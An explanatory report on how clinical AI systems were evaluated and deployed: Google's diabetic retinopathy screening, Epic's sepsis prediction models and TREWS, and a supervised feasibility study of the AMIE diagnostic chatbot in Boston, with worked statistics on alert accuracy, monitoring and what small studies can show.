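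Staff at the Indian sites could take up to three photographs of each eye and, if all three failed, use drops to widen the pupils. If the system still judged either eye ungradable, the patient was referred. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers had set the image quality threshold to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle adjust it. A stricter threshold leads to more referrals, so it is more practical at a clinic with an ophthalmologist on site than at one whose patients must travel for a day to see one.

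In Thailand, large-scale use was mostly a plan in 2024, when Google licensed the model to the Thai company Perceptra and two Indian partners. The companies still needed local regulatory approval. Google set a combined target of six million screenings over ten years at no cost to patients, about one million of them in Thailand. Thailand's Department of Medical Services was working with Google to study cost-effectiveness, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*. Such a study should count patients' travel and lost wages as well as the cost of screening.

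It should also count how many patients reach a specialist. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI screening were almost twice as likely to attend follow-up appointments as a comparison group. The Indian study cannot show whether attendance also rose with the system there. Brant and colleagues estimate that the system has led to the referral of at least 22,200 people with advanced retinopathy since 2019, but they do not report how many were treated.

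## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Google's retinal system reached Thai patients through a supervised study, whereas a sepsis alert from Epic Systems reached American patients as a feature of software their hospitals already used. Epic sells electronic health records to 56% of the country's hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals were running the alert before independent researchers published a thorough evaluation. The developers of a similar tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), introduced it more slowly at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, one hospital at a time.

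Both systems scan patients' records and warn staff about those who may have sepsis or be about to develop it. Unlike the AI Clinician, they do not recommend doses. A warning helps only if staff have not already recognised the sepsis and have time to check the warning.

### Epic's first model at Michigan

Epic built its model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

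In 2021, a University of Michigan team published results for the Epic Sepsis Model from 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (6.6%). The model's AUROC was only 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis (67%). That threshold is within Epic's recommended range, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

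Much of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and did not count alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The first model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A score that rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics may look accurate on stored data, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

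Later work at Michigan supports this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the first model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients had tests or treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, puts the model's accuracy at 87% overall and 53% before doctors had ordered a blood culture.

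### Why most alerts were wrong

The share of alerts that are right depends on how common the condition is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity:

Share right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At Michigan, the model flagged 33% of stays with sepsis. The published counts imply that it also flagged 17% of stays without sepsis, for a specificity of 83%. Of every 1,000 stays, 66 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 22 of those and about 159 of the other 934. Sepsis was therefore present in 12% of the roughly 181 flagged stays, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, counting only the first alert for each patient.

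Even if the model had caught every case of sepsis at the same specificity, 71% of the patients it flagged would still not have had the condition. Raising specificity to 95% instead would have made that share slightly lower, even with two thirds of cases still missed, because patients without sepsis far outnumbered those with it.

Staff who receive many false alarms may stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. According to the 2026 commentary, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The low rate may also be due to a heavy workload or a screen that is awkward to use.

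### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic told Jercich that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

The point about thresholds is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than 67% of cases. Changing the threshold also could not have improved the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on any single threshold. More importantly, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. If earlier treatment had saved even a few of them, the alert might have been worth having, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients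 for each of the 183.

Epic says it began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Epic recommends training the model on each hospital's own data before use and has adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Both changes address weaknesses the Michigan team had identified.

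The second version is better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the second version caught 60% of cases.

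| Version and site | Encounters with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | 6.6% | 33% | 83% | 12% |
| Second version, Michigan | 4.1% | 60% | 83% | 13% |
| Second version, Oregon | 6.4% | 60% | 88% | 26% |
| Second version, Emory | 3.5% | 60% | 94% | 25% |
| Second version, MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 96% | 20% |

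Even with the better model, at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. False alerts are more common when the goal is to predict sepsis within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one such case, counting every score above the threshold. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but most of those remaining would still be false.

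The sensitivity of 60% is also on the high side. The new version is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there to about 42%.

A hospital cannot safely use another hospital's alert threshold. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed many more cases. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version's performance also varied across nine hospitals, based on more than 800,000 encounters. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.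 Continuing to use the first version is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, since the second did better at every site and threshold that Wong and colleagues tested.

### How Johns Hopkins introduced TREWS

Before starting TREWS at each hospital, the developers chose a threshold that would have caught 80% of sepsis cases in that hospital's past records. While the system ran silently, technicians checked how many alerts it raised in different groups of patients, and educators met the clinicians. Some staff then piloted it before the hospital turned it on in the emergency department and all inpatient units. Five hospitals reached that stage between April 2018 and May 2019. Afterwards, the team sent weekly summaries of the number of alerts and how staff had responded.

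By March 2020, TREWS had screened 469,419 encounters and flagged 31,591 of them (6.7%), including 82% of those with sepsis. About one in four flagged encounters involved sepsis, compared with 2.1% of all encounters. The Johns Hopkins researchers used their own definition of sepsis, so these figures do not show that TREWS is more accurate than Epic's second version.

A doctor or other senior clinician recorded an opinion on 89% of the alerts, and on 73% within three hours. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns staff to the alerts.

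Clinicians responded to a high proportion of alerts, but their responses were not always right. They confirmed sepsis in 10,644 patients, but only 5,388 of these met the definition the researchers applied afterwards. The others may include patients whose sepsis the definition missed, patients who did not meet it because they were treated early, and patients whom doctors treated unnecessarily because of the alert. The researchers could not measure overprescribing. Clinicians also dismissed about 2,200 alerts for patients who did have sepsis.

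### Why clinicians used it

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals between October 2018 and April 2019. All preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous alert, which applied fixed rules and interrupted them with a pop-up, sometimes repeatedly for the same patient. TREWS marked the patient in the record system and let staff choose when to open the alert. Several described TREWS as a second pair of eyes, and emergency staff used it to decide whom to see next.

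Few of the clinicians understood how TREWS worked, and some wrongly thought it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. They still trusted it because they had seen it work, colleagues had recommended it, or they had been able to question the developers and ask for changes.

In response to clinicians' feedback, the developers set TREWS to alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Staff could then check the warning at the bedside. The choice probably increased trust but gave up some of the time an early warning is supposed to gain. It also makes the high response rate harder to generalize to systems that warn before any symptom is visible.

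Some interviewees feared that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves. Others worried that regulators might use such systems to enforce standard treatment when a doctor disagreed. Everyone interviewed used TREWS in their daily work, so the study provides little information about people who avoided it. Suchi Saria and Katharine Henry co-wrote the study. Saria founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS, and Henry is entitled to a share of the revenue.

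### Fewer deaths after a prompt response

In 2022, the Johns Hopkins team reported that patients with sepsis were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. This was a cohort study, in which the researchers observed whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly. All of the patients had the system, so the study could not compare care with TREWS to care without it. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Clears AI-Based Sepsis Detection System for Approval* goes too far in presenting the result as evidence that acting on the alerts can reduce deaths from sepsis by 18%, and so does the 2026 commentary in calling the study a trial.

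An invented example shows how the comparison can mislead. Suppose the alert has no effect on anyone. Among 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis, 100 die, and among another 1,000 whose sepsis is hard to recognise, 200 die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the difficult ones.

| | Obvious cases | Difficult cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed promptly | 800 | 400 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 13.3% |
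| Alert not confirmed promptly | 200 | 600 | 20 + 120 = 140 | 17.5% |

Mortality is 24% lower when doctors promptly confirm the alert, although the alert saved nobody. The Johns Hopkins team adjusted for how ill patients were and how their illness appeared, but records rarely capture everything that makes a doctor hesitate to confirm an alert.

There is good reason to suspect such a bias here. In the same five hospitals, clinicians dismissed correct alerts more often when patients lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill, and during evening and night shifts. They also responded more slowly on units with many recent alerts, and a busy unit may give worse care in other ways. Some differences work in the opposite direction. For example, clinicians also dismissed more alerts for younger patients, who are generally less likely to die.

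The link with faster treatment is more direct. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when they dismissed it or did not promptly evaluate it. But this difference, too, partly reflects whether the doctor believed the patient had sepsis. The team could have tested the alert better by randomizing the order in which hospitals introduced it, which would have made the staggered introduction a stepped-wedge trial.

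### Trials and clearance by 2026

Researchers have tested other sepsis alerts in randomised trials. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. Only three of the review's 11 studies, including the Thai trial and the TREWS study, measured effects on real care. Wong and colleagues also cite a 2022 randomised study of an emergency department alert for clinicians and pharmacists that was meant to speed up antibiotics.

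*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that mortality was 19% lower with an alert system. But hospitals often introduce alerts together with staff training and new treatment rules, which may account for some of the difference. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and they call for research on whether Epic's second version reduces deaths.

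The FDA has cleared Bayesian Health's device, which FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* classifies as software to aid in predicting or diagnosing sepsis. A 510(k) clearance means the agency considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA's *510(k) Summary Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* reports evidence from 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, with doctors reviewing the possible sepsis cases. Sensitivity was 79.4% and specificity 89.5%. The company had aimed to show that both were above 80%, allowing for statistical uncertainty, but sensitivity fell short. The agency cleared the device on the evidence as a whole.

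Of the 1,895 flags, 11.7% were right. The share is higher when counted by patient encounter, because one patient can have several false flags. Of the 969 flagged encounters that the summary counts as right or wrong, 185 (19%) were right. Developers of any alert should report both figures, since the first measures accuracy per interruption and the second measures accuracy per patient whom staff must assess.

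Company officials call the system the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The accuracy figures in the FDA summary do not establish that it detects sepsis this early, because they count a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. Some correct flags may therefore have come too late to be a warning.

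### Monitoring an alert in routine use

An alert can get worse after a hospital installs it, even if nobody changes the software. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that this can happen to algorithms that do not learn from new data. It seems to have happened to Epic's first model. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* describes a STAT analysis in which the model's predictive value dropped significantly over time. Dataset shift, a change in the data an alert receives, can come from new kinds of patients, a new laboratory machine, or a change in how staff record a diagnosis.

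A hospital that has used a sepsis alert for a year and knows how it normally performs could monitor it as follows, starting with the problems that appear soonest.

| What to track | Normal level | When to act | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: patients with a blood count in the first hour | 85% | Below 75% for one day | Laboratory connection, then staffing |
| Alert volume | 40 a day | Below 21 or above 59 | Missing data or a software update |
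| Response: alerts that clinicians assess within three hours | 75% | Below 60% for two weeks | False alarms and workload |
| Calibration: sepsis cases among 500 patients given a 10% risk | 50 | Below 30 or above 70 | Changes in patients or in the definition of sepsis |
| Outcome: deaths after a missed case or an ignored alert | Rare | Every death | The patient's full record |

The limits for alert volume assume that alerts arrive independently at an average of 40 a day. The standard deviation is then the square root of 40, or about 6.3, and three standard deviations either side of the average gives a range of 21 to 59. Chance alone would rarely produce a count outside that range. The calibration limits are calculated the same way, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.7. Real counts vary more because of weekends and winter infections, so a hospital should adjust the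 limits using its own past data.

The lower limit on alerts is as important as the upper one, because a week with few alerts could mean that the software has stopped receiving blood results. A hospital should also decide in advance who investigates and who can switch the alert off. Bayesian Health's plan, as outlined in the FDA summary, covers collecting data, investigating any decline, and communicating with users, but the summary does not state how large a decline would lead to action.

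Calibration and outcomes take longer to assess because staff must first establish who had sepsis. Automated definitions take little work to apply, but they depend on which tests and treatments doctors ordered. The hospital should therefore have experts review a random sample of records, including those of patients who never triggered an alert, to find cases that both the software and the doctors missed.

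### When treatment changes the evidence

An alert can appear less accurate when it leads to early treatment. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Prompt treatment keeps ten of those 30 from becoming ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. The records then show 20 correct alerts instead of 30, although care has improved. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it may stop associating those ten patients' warning signs with sepsis and fail to flag later patients who have them.

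An evaluation can also overstate an alert's accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders and so contribute to the diagnosis used to judge whether it was correct. Staff could see the new version's alerts, while the old version ran silently, so this effect could have favoured the new version. The researchers point out that the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. It does not rule one out, because extra diagnoses could have offset cases that treatment prevented.

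Mortality among sepsis patients can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose 15 of 100 sepsis patients die, a mortality of 15%. If an alert leads doctors to diagnose 50 more patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies, mortality falls to 16 in 150, or 10.7%, even though the alert saved no one. A hospital should therefore also track deaths among all the patients it admits.

Wong and colleagues say that running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. They say the wider problem has no standard solution. Hospitals can reduce it by recording when each alert appeared and when treatment began, and by testing a major update silently before it replaces the old version. They could also switch the alert on in randomly chosen units first, which would allow a fair comparison before everyone depended on it.

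### What a small live study could have found

A silent evaluation at a few hospitals would probably have exposed the first Epic model's poor accuracy before any clinician saw an alert. An early live study could then have shown what the alerts were like to work with. The Michigan hospital handles 1,000 stays in little more than a week. In that many stays, the model would have flagged about 181 patients, and staff would have found sepsis in 22 of them, enough to show that most alerts were wrong. An observer on the ward would also have seen alerts arrive for patients already receiving antibiotics.

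Such a study could not have shown whether the alert saved lives. If 15% of sepsis patients die and an alert reduces this to 12%, a trial would need about 2,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, that means about 60,000 hospital stays, and more if the researchers randomised whole hospitals. A short study at one site would also have missed variation between hospitals and any decline in performance over the years. Alert fatigue may take months to develop, so a good response rate in the first few weeks would have been only weak evidence that staff would keep responding.

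The TREWS pilots came close to early live evaluation, since some staff used the alert before everyone else did. But the published analysis of how clinicians responded includes only alerts from after each hospital's full launch, so other hospitals can't use it to see how staff responded during the pilots, when problems would have been easiest to fix.

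## A diagnostic chatbot's first study with patients in Boston

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, have published an early live study in detail, whereas the Johns Hopkins team left its pilots out of its published analysis. Their system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), is a language-model chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before an appointment and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reported the results as a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October.

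AMIE's users are the patients who type to it and the clinicians who later read the conversations. Patients often lack the training that lets a doctor question a strange dose recommendation, and Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that patients cannot always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate advice.

At the start of the study, AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google had not trained further for medicine. The developers wrote separate instructions for five phases of a conversation. AMIE first asks for basic details and the main complaint. It then uses running notes to choose further questions. These notes include a summary of the patient, possible diagnoses and the information still missing. Next, it summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections. It then presents possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor, and answers questions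 until the patient ends the chat.

In earlier tests, trained actors played the patients, and AMIE's diagnoses were at least as good as those of primary care doctors. The doctors had to use text chat, which is not how they normally see patients, so the comparison probably favoured AMIE. Actors also can't reproduce the anxiety, vagueness and unexpected problems of people who are ill. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which reports one of these tests, calls for substantial further research before anyone uses such a system in practice.

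### How the team protected patients

The study ran from April to November 2025 at the hospital's primary care practice, which has about 40,000 patients. Participants had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint, and clinic staff had decided they did not need emergency care. The team excluded pregnant patients because of ethics board restrictions, and mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on them, even in simulation.

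The team began with a pilot of ten patients and five senior doctors, then paused recruitment for a planned safety review, in which hospital staff read every transcript and checked that the supervision was working. The team then resumed recruitment without changing the protocol. Planning a pause in advance is sensible, because a team that is behind on recruitment may otherwise be reluctant to stop. But the reviewers were the study's own staff rather than an independent data and safety monitoring board, and the preprint doesn't state what finding would have prevented the study from resuming.

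One of seven doctors supervised each chat in real time, watching the patient's shared screen with the doctor's camera and microphone off. The doctors were to interrupt if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the chat caused significant emotional distress, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Brodeur and colleagues deliberately kept these criteria broad. This lets supervisors respond to unforeseen dangers, but two supervisors might judge the same chat differently, and the preprint reports no check of how far they agreed.

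Immediately after the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient, answered questions and corrected any errors. Within five days, the patient saw a different clinician, who had been sent the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up, but neither the patient nor the clinician saw it. This let the team evaluate the plans silently while testing the conversation live, a good way to study a riskier function before it can affect care.

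Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors reviewed the patient's records and decided on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's suggestions. The eight-week wait gave time for test results and specialists' opinions to arrive.

### What the supervisors found

Of the 114 patients who started a chat, 100 completed it. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed. Two turned out to have concerns that the study excluded, one about pregnancy and one about mental health. Two of the 100 then missed their appointments, leaving 98 for the analysis.

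No supervisor stopped a chat under the four criteria. The preprint describes three occasions when a supervisor spoke to the patient. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

Reports on the *Lancet* version give a higher count. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one hallucination (a statement with no basis in the source material) and five chats in which supervisors added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. Neither explains why its count differs from the preprint's. The journal version may use a broader definition.

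How often supervisors corrected the chatbot is more informative than the fact that they never stopped a chat. If they corrected or added to six of 98 chats, the rate was about 6%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. Some of the additions may have been trivial, but a question about a possible emergency is important.

A clinician rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and made the patient anxious, according to Hits Radio. The distress may have been too mild to meet the stopping criterion, or it may have developed after the chat. Mentioning cancer was not necessarily a mistake, since a doctor might have mentioned it too. But a doctor can examine the patient and order a test straight away, whereas a patient who hears it from AMIE may wait five days for an appointment.

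### What no stops in 100 chats can show

Suppose each chat has the same probability p of needing a stop. The probability of seeing none in 100 chats is then:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If p is 3%, this comes to 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a system that needed stopping in 3% of chats would get through 100 of them without a stop about one time in 20. Statisticians commonly reject rates that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate compatible with the data is about 3%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of patients. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at 3.6%.

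Rarer harms are much easier to miss.

| True rate of a harm | Chance of seeing none in 100 chats | Chats needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | About 30,000 |

The Boston team took eight months to complete 100 chats. At that pace, 3,000 chats would take 20 years. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. If a chat had preceded each one, a stop rate of 3% would have meant about 44 stops.

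These figures hold only if supervisors recognised every chat that needed stopping. If they recognised only half, the true rate could be about 6%. The calculation also applies only to patients like those in the study, which screened out people with chest pain or suicidal thoughts.

For these reasons, the preprint's conclusion that this use of conversational AI "is safe and feasible" is too strong. The evidence for feasibility is good, but the evidence on safety shows only that serious problems are unlikely to be frequent in supervised chats with selected patients. That is enough to justify a larger study.

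### What constant supervision hides

When a supervisor corrects an error, nobody learns what the patient would have done without the correction. A supervisor questioned one patient about a possible emergency, but the patient did not have one. We therefore don't know whether AMIE would have sent a patient with a real emergency to hospital in time. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's handling of emergencies remains unstudied in real care, because no patient in the study needed emergency treatment.

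Patients also knew that a doctor was watching. They may have typed more carefully, taken the chat more seriously, or avoided challenging AMIE with something they had read online. People using a chatbot alone might behave differently. They would also lack the conversation with a doctor afterwards, which may have reassured the study's patients or helped them organise their thoughts.

Patients viewed AI more favourably after the chat than before it, and the improvement persisted after their appointment. But they completed the second questionnaire after speaking to the supervising doctor, whose reassurance may partly explain their opinion of AI. Even then, fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy.

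Constant supervision also takes up doctors' time. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) say in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Google's announcement of the preprint, that such systems could widen access to care and give doctors back time with patients. But in the study, every patient needed one doctor to watch the chat as well as a clinician for the appointment.

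A team could reduce supervision in steps. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, for which a doctor must rate every reply within 15 minutes. They also describe an earlier version of AMIE, tested in simulation, that gave its diagnoses only to a supervising doctor. At each step, a second doctor could later read the full transcripts and count the errors that the lighter supervision missed. Researchers could also test the supervisors with actors and planted errors, much as the Imperial College researchers tested intensive-care doctors with unsafe doses.

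### How good the diagnoses were

AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three for 73 patients (75%) and at the top for 55 (56%). These figures count very close suggestions as well as exact matches. Two of the three doctors who had decided the final diagnoses judged whether AMIE's suggestions matched them, and both are authors of the study.

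The final diagnosis was also not fully independent of AMIE. The three reviewers hadn't seen its suggestions, but they relied on records written partly by clinicians who had. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis. In those cases, if a clinician adopted AMIE's suggestion and the patient recovered, the suggestion would count as correct whether or not it was. The Toronto team avoided this problem by hiding the kidney model's predictions from surgeons. AMIE did slightly better in the 52 cases without a confirming test than in the 46 with one, as one would expect if clinicians had followed its suggestions. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the 52 cases may have been easier.

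Panels of doctors also compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with the clinicians', without being told which was which. Three doctors rated each case, and the table gives their median rating.

| | Clinician's better | Equal | AMIE's better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 18 | 67 | 13 |
| Management plan | 26 | 47 | 25 |

When the panels scored each plan separately, they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. Their ratings did not differ significantly on the safety or appropriateness of the plans, or on the quality of the diagnoses. A study of 98 patients could miss a moderate difference, so this doesn't establish that AMIE was as good as the clinicians.

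The comparison favoured the clinicians in some ways. They could examine patients and read their medical records, while AMIE had only the chat. Many had also read AMIE's transcript, so the study did not compare AMIE with clinicians working without it. But the researchers shortened the longer list of diagnoses in each pair so that its length would not reveal its source. The longer list was usually AMIE's, and shortening it concealed a possible weakness, because a long list can lead to unnecessary tests and worry.

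The blinding was only partly successful. Raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Brodeur and colleagues cite the 59% figure as a sign that the blinding worked, but that figure counts cases in which raters made no guess.

Clinicians also couldn't have used AMIE's confidence to decide which lists to trust, because it increased as the chats went on whether or not the final list was right.

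### Who took part

Brodeur and colleagues say the study enrolled about 10% of the clinic's urgent visits. That figure includes all 140 people who agreed by phone, 26 of whom never started a chat. The 100 who finished were 7% of the 1,452 visits. The team offered patients $25 for the chat and raised the payment to $50 when recruitment was slow.

Participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. People over 60 made more than half of the urgent visits, while 51% of participants said they were under 50. Many participants were also used to chatbots, with 37% using one several times a week. The proportions of women and of white patients were close to the clinic's.

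The safety measures partly caused this selection. Supervisors needed to see the patient's screen, so participants had to use a laptop or desktop computer rather than a phone. Some needed help with passwords and screen sharing before they could begin. Supervisors noticed that older patients took longer because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines and complicated histories. AMIE may therefore work worst for the patients who are least likely to take part.

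The two patients with excluded concerns show how hard it would be to limit AMIE to suitable patients. Staff had screened everyone, but these two wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their records. If clinics used AMIE routinely with the same screening, about one patient in 57 might raise a subject it was not meant for, and nobody would be watching unless the clinic kept the supervisors.

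### The study read against DECIDE-AI

Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for studies of language models, rather than DECIDE-AI. Their preprint still covers much of the DECIDE-AI checklist.

| DECIDE-AI items | What the preprint reports | What is thin or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use (1, 2, 15) | Setting, task and limits on what AMIE should do | Caution in the conclusion about safety |
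| Patients and users (3, 9) | Reasons for dropping out, age, health literacy, chatbot use | Clinicians' training and experience with AI |
| System (4, 17) | Model, phases of the chat, outputs, reasons for withholding code | The written instructions given to the model |
| Workflow and use (5, 10) | How transcripts reached clinicians and how often they went unread | Length of appointments and supervisors' time |
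| Changes (11) | When and why the model changed | Results for each model |
| Agreement (12) | Whether clinicians thought AMIE had affected their actions | Which suggestions they accepted or rejected |
| Errors and harm (6, 13, 16) | Stopping criteria and each supervisor's remark | An error count for all transcripts, details of missed diagnoses |
| Human factors (7, 14) | Interviews and problems with logging in | A recognised usability measure, learning curves |

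The most important gap concerns item 11. After 50 encounters, AMIE had become slow because the study's computers could not keep up, so the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Brodeur and colleagues report the change, explain it, and say they expected only a minimal loss of performance. But item 11 also calls for reporting what happened to outcomes afterwards, and the main results combine the two models.

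Separate results for each model would have been imprecise. With about 50 patients per model, diagnostic accuracy would have had to fall from 90% to about 68% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Separate results would still have shown whether the supervisors' corrections clustered after the switch. The switch also weakens the evidence on safety, because a team that wanted to continue with Flash would have only about 50 chats without a stop, which is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 6%.

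The preprint reports how often clinicians read the transcript or summary, which is unusually useful for item 10a. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments, and in 16 of those surveys they said they had not had a chance to read either one. Clinicians are therefore known to have read at least one for 44 appointments (45%). The figure would be at most 84%, even if they had done so for every appointment without a survey. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, because AMIE was not connected to the hospital's record system. Some clinicians disliked receiving it outside their usual preparation time, since they then had to review the same patient twice.

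Clinicians found the material helpful for preparing in 33 of the 44 cases and unhelpful in four. The researchers interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most patients in the study, who may not be typical of the rest. These clinicians compared the material to the work of a third-year medical student and said it let them spend the appointment checking information rather than gathering it.

The results on agreement are less useful. In 25 of the 44 cases, clinicians thought that AMIE had definitely or probably changed what they did, but the preprint doesn't describe how. The team already had AMIE's list, the clinician's list and the final diagnosis, so it could have counted how often clinicians adopted a correct suggestion, adopted a wrong one, or rejected a correct one.

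The preprint gives no details of the ten cases in which AMIE's list omitted the final diagnosis. Missing a mild viral infection would matter much less than missing a blood clot. The preprint also doesn't report whether patients came to harm during the eight weeks of follow-up, except to note that the two who missed their appointments did not. The team had reviewed every patient's records, so counting serious adverse events would have taken little extra work.

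A copy of the registration (Syfrah, 2025) lists the study as observational, although patients used a system that could influence their care. Someone searching the register for studies of new interventions might therefore overlook it.

### After the Boston study

The *Lancet* version is more cautious than the preprint. Hits Radio quotes the researchers as saying that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". They want further research on safety, workload, cost and how much supervision AMIE needs. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs in the United Kingdom, called for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care. Google's notice, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), was more enthusiastic, but a study without a comparison group cannot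 establish such a benefit.

Google's other recent work on AMIE uses simulation. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that AMIE's plans over several visits were no worse than those of primary care doctors. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) describes a version that talks to patients by video. Video could give AMIE some of what it lacked in Boston, such as tone of voice, but the Boston results don't cover that version.

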